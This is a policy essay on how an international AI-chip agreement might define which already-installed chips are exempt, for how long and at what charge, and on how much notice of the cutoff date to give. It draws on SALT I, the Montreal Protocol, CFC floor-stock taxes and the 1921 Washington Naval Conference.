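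Bidding may not move chips as easily as the example assumes. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that the chips Nvidia designed for China made up 17% to 19% of the capacity it sold in each of the first three quarters of 2023, even though Chinese companies were ordering ahead of expected controls. (The share fell to about 5% in the fourth quarter, when the controls applied.) The estimates probably rely partly on Nvidia's own statements about China, so they don't independently confirm that rationing held the share steady.

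Governments may care about such shifts more than the total. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. A government that agrees might outbid others for chips even if it knew that the world's stock could not grow any faster.

### How fast the exempt stock shrinks

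Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because sales are growing so fast that retirements make little difference to them. After a cutoff, only retirements would change the exempt stock, and there is little good data on them.

The best-known failure figures come from Meta, which in 2024 described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the training about 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, roughly 9% of the chips would have failed per year. Technicians can often restart or repair a chip, so permanent losses were probably lower. In their accounts, companies assume shorter lives than a low failure rate would suggest. Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, and Meta uses five and a half. Companies base these estimates on when they expect to want better hardware, as well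 as on when the hardware will break.

According to Epoch AI, older generations of Nvidia chips now fall below half of the company's cumulative capacity about four years after their introduction. This is because customers keep buying newer chips, which an agreement would restrict. The table shows how much capacity would be left from an exempt stock of 100 if owners were not allowed to replace the chips they lose. The first three cases assume steady rates of loss, and the last assumes that every chip runs until it is exactly six years old.

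| Years after the cutoff | 3% lost a year | 9% lost a year | 20% lost a year | All retire at six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 91 | 80 | 99 |
| 3 | 91 | 75 | 51 | 94 |
| 5 | 86 | 62 | 33 | 60 |
| 6 | 83 | 57 | 26 | 0 |

The last column falls late because the stock is young. When capacity doubles every nine months, chips less than two years old make up 84% of the stock. If chips wear out with age instead of failing at random, most of the exempt stock would survive for four years and then disappear within about two years. Drafters who expected a steady decline would see hardly any at first, and owners would want replacements at about the same time.

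If 9% of chips failed each year, the failures would cancel the effect of a 10% rush in about seven months. A year's delay in setting the cutoff would raise the number of chips from 100 to 252, and failures would take nearly ten years to bring it back down to 100.

Better algorithms could far more than offset these losses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If 9% of the chips were lost annually, about 75 of every 100 would remain after three years, but with algorithms 27 times more efficient, those 75 could do what would have taken about 2,000 at the cutoff. At that rate of improvement, owners would have to lose two-thirds of their chips every year for the stock's capability to stay the same.

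That estimate concerns training, and it may not hold under an agreement. Researchers test new algorithms on chips, so a frozen stock could slow their progress, while AI systems that do research could speed it up. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year according to Epoch AI, partly because hardware got cheaper. The exempt stock would become less capable over time only if restrictions on research held algorithmic progress below about 10% a year if 9% of chips fail annually, or below 25% if 20% fail. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, 100 exempt chips would take about eleven months to match the 252 that a year's delay would allow.

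## Writing the exemption: which chips qualify, for how long and at what price

Two drafts with the same cutoff date can exempt very different numbers of chips. One might permanently exempt every chip ordered by that date, while another exempts only chips already running, and only for three years. In the rule for buying early, the definition of "installed" affects e, the chance that a chip will be exempt. The length and price of the exemption affect S, the chip's scarcity value.

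### What "installed" means

A drafter could treat an AI chip as installed at any of six points between the order and the first day of use.

| Qualifying event | Proof | Who gains most | How to meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Signed contract | Anyone with good credit | Cancellable orders, backdated contracts |
| Paid for | Bank records | Cash-rich companies and governments | Refundable deposits, loans from the seller |
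| Fabricated | Maker's test records and serial numbers | Chipmakers, and buyers with reserved factory time | Defective chips, processors without memory |
| Delivered | Customs and freight records | Owners with warehouses but no power | Crates of scrap, one crate delivered twice |
| Racked | Inspection of serial numbers on site | Owners with finished buildings | Dead chips, chips moved between inspections |
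| Powered on | Metered electricity and a timed test | Owners with power | Batches that take turns in one powered hall |

Exempting chips that were ordered but not yet delivered would be the worst mistake. If buyers had ordered a full year of output, the exemption would have the same effect as delaying the cutoff by a year. Orders also cost little to place, and many are never delivered, as happened with most of the reported H20 orders in early 2025.

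The gap between chips delivered and chips powered on is smaller but still large. A "delivered" test would immediately exempt the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents that may be waiting in crates or unpowered data halls, while a "powered on" test would exempt only those whose owners found electricity by the cutoff date.

Documents are weak evidence of a date when money depends on it. On January 1, 1990, the United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals and imported goods made with them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. According to an audit guide from the IRS, the American tax authority, importers could avoid the tax with a letter in which the foreign manufacturer denied using the chemicals. In many letters, the manufacturer claimed to have stopped using them on exactly January 1, 1990, or never to have used them, at a time when large American companies were struggling to stop.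 In 1994 the IRS set eight requirements for the letters, including an officer's signature and details of the replacement equipment, but the letters were still inadequate. Its agents had no better evidence until 2006, when a laboratory test could detect traces of the chemicals on the boards.

Chip owners would be tempted to backdate delivery notes to the day before the cutoff. A running chip is harder to fake, provided that inspectors make the owner run every claimed chip at the same time. Otherwise the owner could run one batch after another in the same powered hall and return each to storage once it qualified. With cooling and its share of the server, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, which an inspector can check against the site's electricity meter. Requiring a month of continuous running would make the deception expensive.

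This test is hard on an owner who bought chips in good faith and is waiting for a grid connection. It also rewards anyone who can bring in temporary generators. Drafters will therefore face pressure to add a clause for unfinished data centres. Two earlier treaties contained similar clauses.

### Missile launchers under construction, 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, formally the *Interim Agreement* (1972), on May 26 and promised not to start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1. A statement agreed the same day let each side complete launchers under "active construction" at signature. The agreement limited submarines to the number in service and under construction at signature.

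On land, only the Soviet Union could use the clause. According to an introduction to the *Interim Agreement*, the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and was building none, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in service and under construction. That total does not show how many were unfinished. For submarines, the two governments went further and specified numbers. The Soviet Union started from 740 launchers, including those under construction, and could reach 950 on 62 modern submarines. The United States started from 656 and could reach 710 on 44. Each side could exceed its starting figure only by retiring older launchers.

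The agreement left a gap of five weeks for land-based missile silos, between its signature and July 1, 1972. It did not prohibit starting a silo in mid-June, but the statement on completing silos did not cover one started then. The two delegations had also agreed that, from the date of signature, neither would do anything that the agreement would later prohibit. This did not settle whether such a silo was allowed, because the agreement prohibited only starts after July 1. Five weeks was probably too short for anyone to exploit the gap by building silos, but at the current pace the world's stock of AI chips grows by about 9% in that time.

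The later disputes were mostly about what counted as a launcher and when it began to count. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) is a hostile account by a conservative think tank, but it works through the State Department's report on Soviet compliance. In 1973 American surveillance detected the Soviet Union digging about 150 new silos. They were cylindrical, with blow-away doors and the kind of suspension used in missile launchers. Soviet officials said they were underground launch control centres. The United States closed the discussion only in early 1977, on the basis that the silos were "currently used as launch control facilities". Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would risk such a large and visible violation.

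A half-built data centre would raise the same difficulty. The shell, the electrical transformers and much of the cooling look alike whether the owner plans to install AI chips or ordinary servers, so an exemption for sites "under construction" would let an owner claim more AI chips than they had planned to install.

By 1978 the argument had moved to submarines. The Heritage Foundation counted 64 Soviet boats against the 62 allowed, and the Carter administration replied that the extra two did not count because they had not yet undergone sea trials. The written ceiling limited the dispute to those two boats. Without it, the governments would have had to agree on what every Soviet shipyard had been building on one day in May 1972.

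### CFC plants under construction, 1987

Article 2(6) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* dealt with unfinished factories. The Protocol measured each country's later cuts from its production in 1986. A developed country with a plant still unfinished could add the plant's future output to its 1986 figure, as though the plant had been running all along, on these conditions:

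- The plant was under construction or contract before September 16, 1987, the day of signing.
- National legislation had provided for it before January 1, 1987.
- The country completed it by December 31, 1990.
- The extra production did not raise the country's yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms a head.

The country also had to notify the Protocol's secretariat. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* listed the Soviet Union's right to complete its plants among the treaty's loopholes. The Soviet five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 probably explains both the condition about legislation and the completion deadline.

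The legislation test is worth copying because a buyer can backdate a private contract far more easily than a government can alter a law it has published. Building permits and applications for grid connections could serve as similar evidence for data centres.

The limit per head excluded heavy users such as the United States, which consumed 330,094 tonnes in 1986, or about 1.4 kilograms a head. A similar limit for chips would be much harder to negotiate. Based on Epoch AI's shares, the United States has roughly 120 H100-equivalents for every thousand people and China has about four. A limit per head would therefore let China finish almost anything while stopping American projects, and the American government would surely refuse it. A fixed number of unfinished chips for each party is more likely to be accepted.

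The parties narrowed the clause at their first meeting, in May 1989, less than two years after the Protocol was agreed. In a clarification, ECOLEX's *Decision I/12G* (1989), they agreed that the Protocol's freeze left no room for production to rise under Article 2(6), that nobody could use the clause to produce more for export to countries outside the treaty, and that it applied only to plants whose governments had notified the secretariat.

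There is little public record of what the Soviet Union built. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990) listed the country among those that had supplied complete figures for 1986. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) noted that the Soviet figures, 126,884 tonnes of consumption, were actually for 1990 and that this needed clarification. That consumption was about 0.45 kilograms a head, just inside the limit. Neither report connects the figures with Article 2(6), but using 1990 data for 1986 could have brought the output of new plants into the baseline. A World Bank project report found that Russian production of ozone-depleting substances peaked at 118,000 tonnes in 1990, the last year for finishing a plant under the clause, though ordinary growth followed by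 the Soviet collapse would have produced the same peak.

Both treaties suggest that a clause for unfinished data centres should use a closed list of sites rather than a general definition of which sites qualify. Each party would list its sites at signature, giving each site's capacity in H100-equivalents, a public permit issued before the talks began, and a date by which the chips must be running. Any part of a site that missed the date would be removed from the list. A short allowance is enough for chips in transit; the American rule of November 2026 gave qualifying shipments 30 days.

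### How long the exemption lasts

A shorter exemption is worth less, so it also weakens the rush. Suppose the scarcity value of 100 in the earlier example builds up at 20 a year over five years. With the earlier numbers (q = 0.3 and k = 20), buyers who are certain of the exemption rush only if S is above 67.

| Term of the exemption | Scarcity value S | Do buyers rush? |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, the chip's whole working life | 100 | Yes |
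| Ends after three years | 60 | No |
| Covers all of an owner's chips at first, then 20 percentage points less each year | 60 | No |
| Owner may replace the chip for ever | 200 (at a 10% discount rate) | Yes |

A short exemption may deter buyers even more than estimated above, because scarcity takes time to appear. European refrigerant prices barely moved in the first two years of quotas, so a two-year exemption would have been worth almost nothing. But if buyers put the chance of an agreement at 50%, they rush whenever S is above 40, and a three-year exemption is then too long to prevent a rush.

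An exemption that ends on a fixed date can be worth as much to the owner as one that shrinks gradually. But a fixed date keeps all the exempt chips running until the last day, when every owner has a reason to lobby for more time, while a gradual reduction spreads the losses out. The Montreal Protocol reduced production gradually by capping it at a falling percentage of each country's baseline. Under the schedule in the 1991 UNEP report, a tonne that a new plant added to the baseline allowed a tonne of yearly production at first, half a tonne from 1995, 0.15 tonnes from 1997 and nothing from 2000.

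Buyers will give less weight to an exemption's end date if they don't believe the exemption will end then. The Interim Agreement was to last five years from October 1972, yet in June 1978 Americans were still arguing about whether Soviet submarines exceeded its ceilings. Temporary exemptions could also outlast their terms. Requiring every party's consent to an extension would make the end date more believable, because a party with few exempt chips would have little reason to agree.

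#### Old equipment that stays in service

Experience with power plants is a reason to give the exemption an end date rather than wait for the chips to wear out. In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that stricter American rules for new plants made electric utilities' equipment about three years older on average, but found no clear effect on total emissions.

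Chip owners would have an even stronger reason to keep their old chips. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000, against a purchase price of about $31,000 in 2025. An owner who can't buy a newer chip to use the same space and power has little reason to retire the old one while its output is worth more than its electricity. So the five- or six-year lifespan that companies assume in their accounts is a poor guide to how long an exempt chip would run.

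Factories can also keep producing after a ban. Russian plants produced 12,070 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1998, according to the World Bank, after the deadline for developed countries had passed. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reported that ten donor countries then committed $19 million to compensate the producers for closing by 2000, on top of $10 million from an international environmental fund. Any plants finished under Article 2(6) would have been among those the donors paid to close.

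#### Sales to new owners

An exemption that ends when the chip changes hands is worth less, because the owner can't pass it on to the highest bidder. It also stops speculators from buying chips before the cutoff only to resell them. But a buyer can get around this rule by acquiring the company that owns the chips, or by renting the chips for the rest of their working lives. The rule would have to cover changes of control and long leases, and it would still need an exception for bankruptcies.

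Tying the exemption to a site may be simpler. SALT I did this almost by accident, because its ban on starting new silos also prevented either side from moving an old one. An inspector who knows where the exempt chips are can check that they are still there. The owner can't move them to a place with cheaper electricity, but that seems tolerable. A complete ban on transfers would hurt latecomers, though, who might otherwise buy exempt capacity from countries that have plenty. One compromise is to let an owner sell ten chips if it destroys, say, two more.

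#### Broken chips and better ones

If a draft lets owners replace broken chips, it should limit computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because replacing an A100 with an H100 triples the capacity without changing the chip count.

The United States learned this from SALT I, which let each side modernise its missile launchers. The two delegations agreed that silo dimensions would grow by no more than 10% to 15%. That limit was loose, because a silo 15% deeper and 15% wider holds 52% more. The Soviet Union replaced the SS-11, a missile of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, of about 100 cubic metres, and American intelligence detected no silo enlarged beyond the limit. The American delegation had declared in 1972 that it would treat any missile much bigger than the existing light ones as heavy, but the Soviet delegation had not agreed, and the State Department concluded that the new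 missile did not violate the agreement.

A chip agreement can prevent owners from holding a broken chip and its replacement at the same time by requiring them to hand over the broken one before the new one leaves the factory. SALT I allowed such an overlap, because the Soviet Union had to begin dismantling old launchers when the submarine that replaced them started its sea trials. By 1976, it was late in dismantling 41 of the 51 launchers due. It admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, and agreed to send no more missile submarines on trials until it had caught up.

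### Charging for the exemption

A drafter can also let owners keep their exempt chips for a fee. The closest model is the floor stocks tax, a tax on goods held in inventory on the day a new or higher tax begins. When the United States taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, manufacturers and importers paid the main tax when they sold or used the chemicals. Congress set rates that rose nearly every January, so without a further tax, a distributor could have saved money by stocking up in December. Boroshok's paper for the IRS, *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, explained that the floor stocks tax was meant to remove that saving.

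Under the regulation, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Floor stocks tax*, whoever held legal title at the first moment of January 1 was liable for the tax, even if the goods had not yet arrived. The holder multiplied each chemical's weight in pounds by the new tax rate and by a factor for the damage it does to the ozone layer (1 for CFC-12, 10 for halon-1301), then subtracted the tax already paid. For CFC-12, the tax due was 30 cents a pound in 1992, when the rate rose from $1.37 to $1.67, and $1.68 a pound in 1993, when it rose to $3.35. Payment was due on June 30. Anyone with less than 400 pounds of the most common chemicals usually owed nothing but still had to take an inventory.

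In 1993, 1,032 businesses reported $47.8 million in floor stocks tax, of which $33.7 million was for CFC-12. The rate was $1.68 a pound, so they must have held about 20 million pounds of CFC-12 on January 1. That was a large stock compared with the 27 million pounds the country needed each year by the end of the decade. Nobody seems to have measured the tax's effect on hoarding.

The tax seems to have had a limited effect. It took away what a hoarder saved by buying before a tax increase, but it left the profit from scarcity. Someone who bought CFC-12 in 1992 and sold it after the 1996 ban paid each January's increase and still gained from any further rise in the price. Boroshok mentions another view of the chemical taxes as a whole, that they captured windfall profits that producers would otherwise have made from the limits on production. A charge on exempt chips would need to capture windfall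 profits too, with a rate based on the chips' scarcity value.

#### Gaps to close

The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals covered only chemicals that a business held for sale or for use in making other goods. A grocery chain paid nothing on the reserve it kept for its own refrigerators, and a bank paid nothing on the halon in its fire extinguishers. The same rule would exempt most owners of AI chips, who use them or rent them out, so a charge on chips has to cover equipment in use.

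In 1990, mixing a chemical with any other ingredient was enough to avoid the tax. From 1991 the ingredient had to serve the purpose of the mixture, and from 1992 a stabiliser alone no longer counted. The regulation treated each business unit with its own employer number as a separate person, so a group of companies could in principle spread its stock among subsidiaries to keep each below the 400-pound threshold. A chip agreement should add up all the chips under common control before applying a threshold.

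#### The size of the charge

With a charge of c on each exempt chip, buying early pays when

q[e(S − c) − (1 − e)L] > k.

In the earlier example where the exemption is certain, a charge of 50 cuts the expected gain from 30 to 0.3 × 50 = 15. This is less than the cost of 20, so owners wait. When the exemption is certain, the smallest charge that stops the rush is S − k/q, which the table shows for k = 20.

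| Chance of an agreement, q | S = 50 | S = 100 | S = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 33 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 78 | 178 |

A charge of 50 is more than enough when the agreement is 30% likely, but too little at 50%. A fixed charge would therefore become too low as the talks neared success, when most buyers would be paying attention. Drafters could set it high from the start or combine it with an end date. If a three-year term reduces S to 60, a charge of 20 is enough at q = 0.5.

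Nobody will know S in advance, and if a government guesses too low, the rush will happen anyway. If the agreement allows some new chips each year and auctions the permits, the auction price directly measures scarcity, and the parties could base a yearly charge on it.

A charge does less to restrain governments. When a state-owned company pays its own government's treasury, the state loses no money, and a tax cannot collect the value R that a government puts on being ahead of its rival. With R at 50, a charge of 50 leaves the expected gain at 0.3 × (50 + 50) = 30, the same as with no charge. A charge would restrain the state only if the state had to pay into a fund it does not control or give up part of its capacity.

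### What owners will object to

Owners will say that they bought their chips legally and a charge punishes them after the fact. The objection is strong for anyone who bought before a limit was expected, and charging those owners would achieve little, because it can't change what they have already bought. At $15,500 for each H100-equivalent, half the 2025 price, a charge on all 57 million would also cost owners nearly $900 billion. Charging only for chips installed after the governments announce their terms would deter the rush just as well. Those buyers would have had warning, much as American distributors knew each December what their January stock would cost them.

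Owners will also complain that they would have to pay for their chips' scarcity value before earning any money from it. A company with 100,000 newly installed H100s would owe $1.55 billion. Letting owners pay in instalments or in chips would help. An owner that thinks the scarcity will never come should be free to refuse the exemption and run its chips under the ordinary rules.

A chip does not have to stop working when its exemption ends, which answers lenders who may object that a three-year limit undermines a six-year loan. Under terms like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the chip would keep earning money under monitoring, and the borrower would lose only the advantage of being exempt. A loan that is sound only because of that advantage is a bet on scarcity, and there is no reason for the agreement to protect it.

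Owners with half-finished buildings have a better case, since a utility's delay is not their fault. The closed list protects them up to the amount their government declared at signature. In some cases the government will have given the places on the list to a competitor, and the treaty can't do much about that.

The hardest objection to answer is that charges and short terms will encourage owners to hide chips. An owner could avoid a $15,500 charge by leaving an H100 off a form, and the incentive to do so grows with the charge. A penalty of ten times the charge would outweigh that incentive only if inspectors found at least one hidden chip in ten.

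## Choosing how much notice to give

Governments can announce a cutoff date in advance, make it take effect on the day they announce it, or agree on it in secret and reveal it later. Less notice gives owners less time to build before the cutoff, but it requires more secrecy, which makes it hard to get legislatures and allies to agree.

| Cutoff date | Who must know beforehand | How long they must keep quiet | What a leak does |
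|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance | Only the drafters | Until the announcement | Starts the rush a little sooner |
| Takes effect on announcement | Leaders, negotiators and enforcement agencies | Days or weeks | Gives whoever hears it a private deadline to beat |
| Agreed in secret, revealed later | The same people in every party | Months | Before the date, starts a private rush; after it, helps owners forge the right paperwork |

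Owners who know the cutoff date in advance can wait until the last few weeks and then buy the newest chips available. A cutoff that takes effect when it is announced, as in several American chip rules, prevents this. A secret date is safest if it is the day the governments agree on it, because a later leak cannot help anyone install a chip in time.

### Hughes's surprise in 1921

The closest precedent is an American proposal to limit navies. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. In July, the United States approached the main naval powers about a conference. President Warren Harding had wanted a large build-up before it to gain an advantage, but his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, thought this would provoke rivals to build more, according to The National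 Interest's *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes*.

Hughes also persuaded Harding to break with usual diplomatic practice and not show the American plan to other delegations first. Hamilton and Hamilton's *Taking Stock of Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes* explains that Hughes feared giving opponents too much room to manoeuvre. So he kept the plan secret more to win the negotiation than to prevent a rush to build.

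A small group prepared the plan. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* recounts that a board of senior officers first proposed limits based on what the navy needed, which would have enlarged the American fleet. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and Admiral William Pratt suggested basing the limits on the ships each country already had. Their committee submitted three drafts on October 20, and one contained the submarine limits that Hughes announced 23 days later.

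Hughes presented the plan on November 12 to an audience that included Congress and some 400 journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). He proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships for at least ten years and abandon those already under construction. The United States would scrap 15 unfinished ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 old ones. He then named the British and Japanese ships that should be scrapped too.

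The full proposal, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), treated smaller vessels differently. Each navy could complete any cruiser, destroyer, submarine or aircraft carrier whose keel it had laid by November 11. Hughes announced this date a day later, so no navy could respond to his speech by starting more ships that would qualify. The proposal also prohibited making parts for replacement capital ships before a government had authorised the ships. A chip agreement would need a similar rule to stop parties from stockpiling memory.

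The speech was not binding, and negotiations continued for 12 weeks. The American battleship West Virginia, which Hughes had offered to scrap, was launched on November 19, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Negotiators later chose to keep the West Virginia instead of the Washington because the navy had spent more on it. Work already done can therefore influence what gets exempted, even after a surprise announcement.

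### Was the Mutsu finished?

Hughes listed the Japanese battleship Mutsu for scrapping as "launched", meaning afloat but incomplete. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it. Old Tokyo's *Imperial Japanese Navy Battleship Mutsu, c. 1925* dates the commissioning to October 24, 19 days before the speech. The ship joined a battleship division on December 1, 19 days after the speech. A navy can commission a ship before it is fully built, so whether the Mutsu counted as finished depended on the definition used.

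In February, the British government expected the Mutsu to be ready by the middle of the year, according to Hansard (1921), the record of debates in Parliament. If that forecast was sound, the ship was late, and the October date doesn't show that Japan rushed to finish it before the conference.

Japan refused to give it up. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the chief Japanese delegate, pleaded for the ship because of the strength of feeling at home, Papers Past shows. Hughes answered that if Japan kept it, the United States and Britain would have to build too. The three chief delegates negotiated the terms at Hughes's home in December, as the naval history site Navy General Board describes:

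- Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped the old battleship Settsu.
- The United States completed the Colorado and the West Virginia, and scrapped the North Dakota and the Delaware.
- Britain gained the right to build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, and agreed to scrap four older ones.

Exempting one disputed ship therefore led to exemptions or building rights for four others. The table gives the numbers of ships in Hughes's proposal and the tonnages from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

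| Country | New ships to abandon, as proposed | Old ships to scrap, as proposed | Tons given up, as proposed | Tons given up, as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 449,000 | 415,000 |

The total tonnage given up fell by about 5%, from 1,878,000 to 1,777,000 tons. That percentage understates how much disarmament was lost, because Britain could also build up to 70,000 tons of new ships, which would be more modern than those it scrapped.

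Britain had formally ordered the four new British ships in the table a few weeks before the conference. Navy General Board says historians agree it did so only to have something to bargain away. The Treasury did not intend to pay for the ships, yet the negotiators counted them among Britain's sacrifices. Hughes had kept the contents of his plan secret, but the conference was public knowledge, and that was enough warning for a government to place orders it could later trade.

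The United States and Japan also disagreed about whether to count half-built ships as part of each navy's existing strength, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921). The American government wanted to count them, which supported its case for giving Japan only three-fifths of the American tonnage. It was claiming credit for ships it had offered to scrap. If a chip agreement counted half-built data centres as existing capacity, owners would have a reason to start more of them even if none could qualify for an exemption.

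Surprise also left doubt about what the delegates had accepted. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that in 1929 Japan's ambassador told the Secretary that the Japanese delegation had expressed only general agreement in 1921, without committing itself on smaller ships. The ambassador said the delegation could not have taken any other position so soon after Hughes's "bombshell".

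Hughes got a treaty that stopped most construction, so surprise did not prevent an agreement. But he had an advantage that chip negotiators would lack, because nobody could start and finish a battleship in the 12 weeks between the speech and the signing. At the current pace, the world's stock of AI chips grows by about 24% in 12 weeks.

### When nobody knows the date

If governments keep a future cutoff secret, owners have no deadline to aim at. They may still hurry, because every month they wait brings a risk of missing it. Suppose that the chance of the cutoff arriving is 5% in any month, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within a year is

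1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

so an owner who waits a year has a 46% chance of being too late.

In the rule for buying early, that 46% replaces q, because buying now makes a difference only if the cutoff comes before the owner would otherwise have bought. As before, the scarcity value S is 100, the loss L on a non-exempt chip is 60, and the cost k of buying a year early is 20. If any chip installed before the cutoff is sure to be exempt, buying now has an expected gain of 46 and costs 20. Owners rush if they think the chance of exemption is at least about 65%. At 2% a month, the chance of missing the cutoff by waiting a year is only 22%, and owners rush only if they are at least 96% sure of an exemption.

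An unknown cutoff date may start the rush sooner than a known one. An owner who knew the cutoff was a year away could wait eleven months before buying, but one who didn't know the date would have reason to buy now. Without a known date, each owner would buy less at the last minute, but more owners might be buying at any given time.

Secrecy works better when buyers fear that the date has already passed. Suppose that the governments will reveal the cutoff six months after it occurs, and that buyers know about the delay but not the date. As long as they have heard nothing, they know only that the cutoff had not occurred six months ago. The chance that it has occurred since then is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. In that case a new chip is already too late, and its owner loses 60. Otherwise the owner gains 100 if the cutoff comes within the next year. The expected gain is

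0.74 × 0.46 × 100 − 0.26 × 60 ≈ 18

which is less than the cost of 20, so owners wait. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

| Delay before the date is revealed | Chance that it has already passed | Expected gain from buying a year early | Do owners rush? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46 | Yes |
| 3 months | 14% | 31 | Yes |
| 6 months | 26% | 18 | No |
| 12 months | 46% | −3 | No |

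A secret date thus deters early buying only if late buyers doubt that they will be exempt and believe that governments will enforce a date nobody could have known about. If they expect lobbying to produce a more generous date, most of the deterrent effect disappears.

Governments could create the same doubt without secrecy by warning publicly, when talks begin, that chips installed from that day on may not qualify for the exemption. In the 5% example, owners would stop rushing once the warning led them to put the chance of exemption below 65%. A public warning would also be fairer to people who buy chips in good faith, and it would weaken the complaint that governments had changed the rules retroactively.

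### Keeping the secret

The calculation favours a delay of about six months, but officials in several countries may not be able to keep the date secret that long. Suppose that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. If 15 people know for three weeks, the chance of a leak is about 5%. If 50 know for six months, it is about 78%. The 0.5% figure is only illustrative, but the results suggest why a hidden date in an agreement between governments might be more likely to leak than a plan like Hughes's.

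Ratification also makes the cutoff date hard to keep secret. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US senators who vote, and they can hardly debate it without learning the date. Hughes dealt with this by having two senior senators, the Republican Henry Cabot Lodge and the Democrat Oscar Underwood, appointed to the delegation, and only one senator voted against the naval treaty. Briefing a few leaders early may be practical, but the date has to be public by the time the treaty reaches a vote. Legislators might also object that the date has already exposed their constituents to losses.

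Allies will also want a say. Hughes surprised Britain and Japan, but the United States was offering the largest sacrifices itself. Under a chip agreement, much of the enforcement would fall to countries that make chips or the machines that produce them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Their governments might resent being asked to stop exports at a few hours' notice. They could prepare the legal powers to do so in advance without being told the date. Scher and colleagues argue that measures for rapid adoption should be ready before world leaders decide to act. Preparing early would also shorten the time anyone had to keep a secret.

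Anyone who knew the date could profit from it. An official could tip off a data-centre company or bet against Nvidia's shares. Governments could bar people with access from trading in chips or related shares, and log who knew what and when. But each government could still tell its favoured companies to install chips before the date. If the cutoff is the day of agreement, no one has time to build after agreeing on the date, but a government that expects an agreement can still build beforehand.

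Governments can hide the exact date and perhaps the terms, but they can't easily hide that they are discussing a limit. Open talks alert buyers, much as press reports alerted Chinese companies to American chip controls. This favors a cutoff date in the past, which removes the reason to rush but requires reliable records.

### Between signature and entry into force

Even a surprise announcement leaves a gap before the agreement becomes binding. Delegates signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922, and it entered into force on August 17, 1923, more than 18 months later. At the current pace, the stock of AI chips would quadruple in that time. If the cutoff fell on or before signature, chips installed in the gap would not be exempt, but their owners could still use them freely until the agreement took effect.

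Governments don't always exploit such a gap. By December 1922, Japan had stopped work on four capital ships and partly dismantled eleven, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*. The conference had also passed a resolution on selling ships before ratification, listed in U.S. Naval War College (1921). Without a rule of this kind, a government could have sold ships it had just promised to scrap.

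#### Article 18

The weakest protection is Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under it, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

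Article 18 would do little to stop a rush. The duty falls on states, so a private company's purchase would not ordinarily breach it. Buying more chips might also be compatible with the treaty's purpose, especially if the text exempted everything installed before entry into force. A government can also end the duty by announcing that it won't ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

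The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed a rush of testing before its limit took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on July 3, 1974, but its 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests was to apply only from March 31, 1976. The United States used the interval to bring forward tests of larger warheads. One of these tests, Colby, took place 17 days before the deadline and exceeded the coming limit several times over. Article 18 would not have prevented the tests, even if the Vienna Convention had been in force then, because the treaty deliberately set no limit for those months. The two governments then said they would respect the limit, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

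#### A standstill

A standstill can be stronger because it prohibits building, but it is usually only a political promise. The nuclear testing pause of 1958 is an example. On August 22, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend tests when talks began on October 31. Between September 12 and October 30, the United States conducted 37 tests in Nevada, some of them small safety experiments. The Soviet Union also tested heavily that autumn, including twice in the first days of November. The pause then lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

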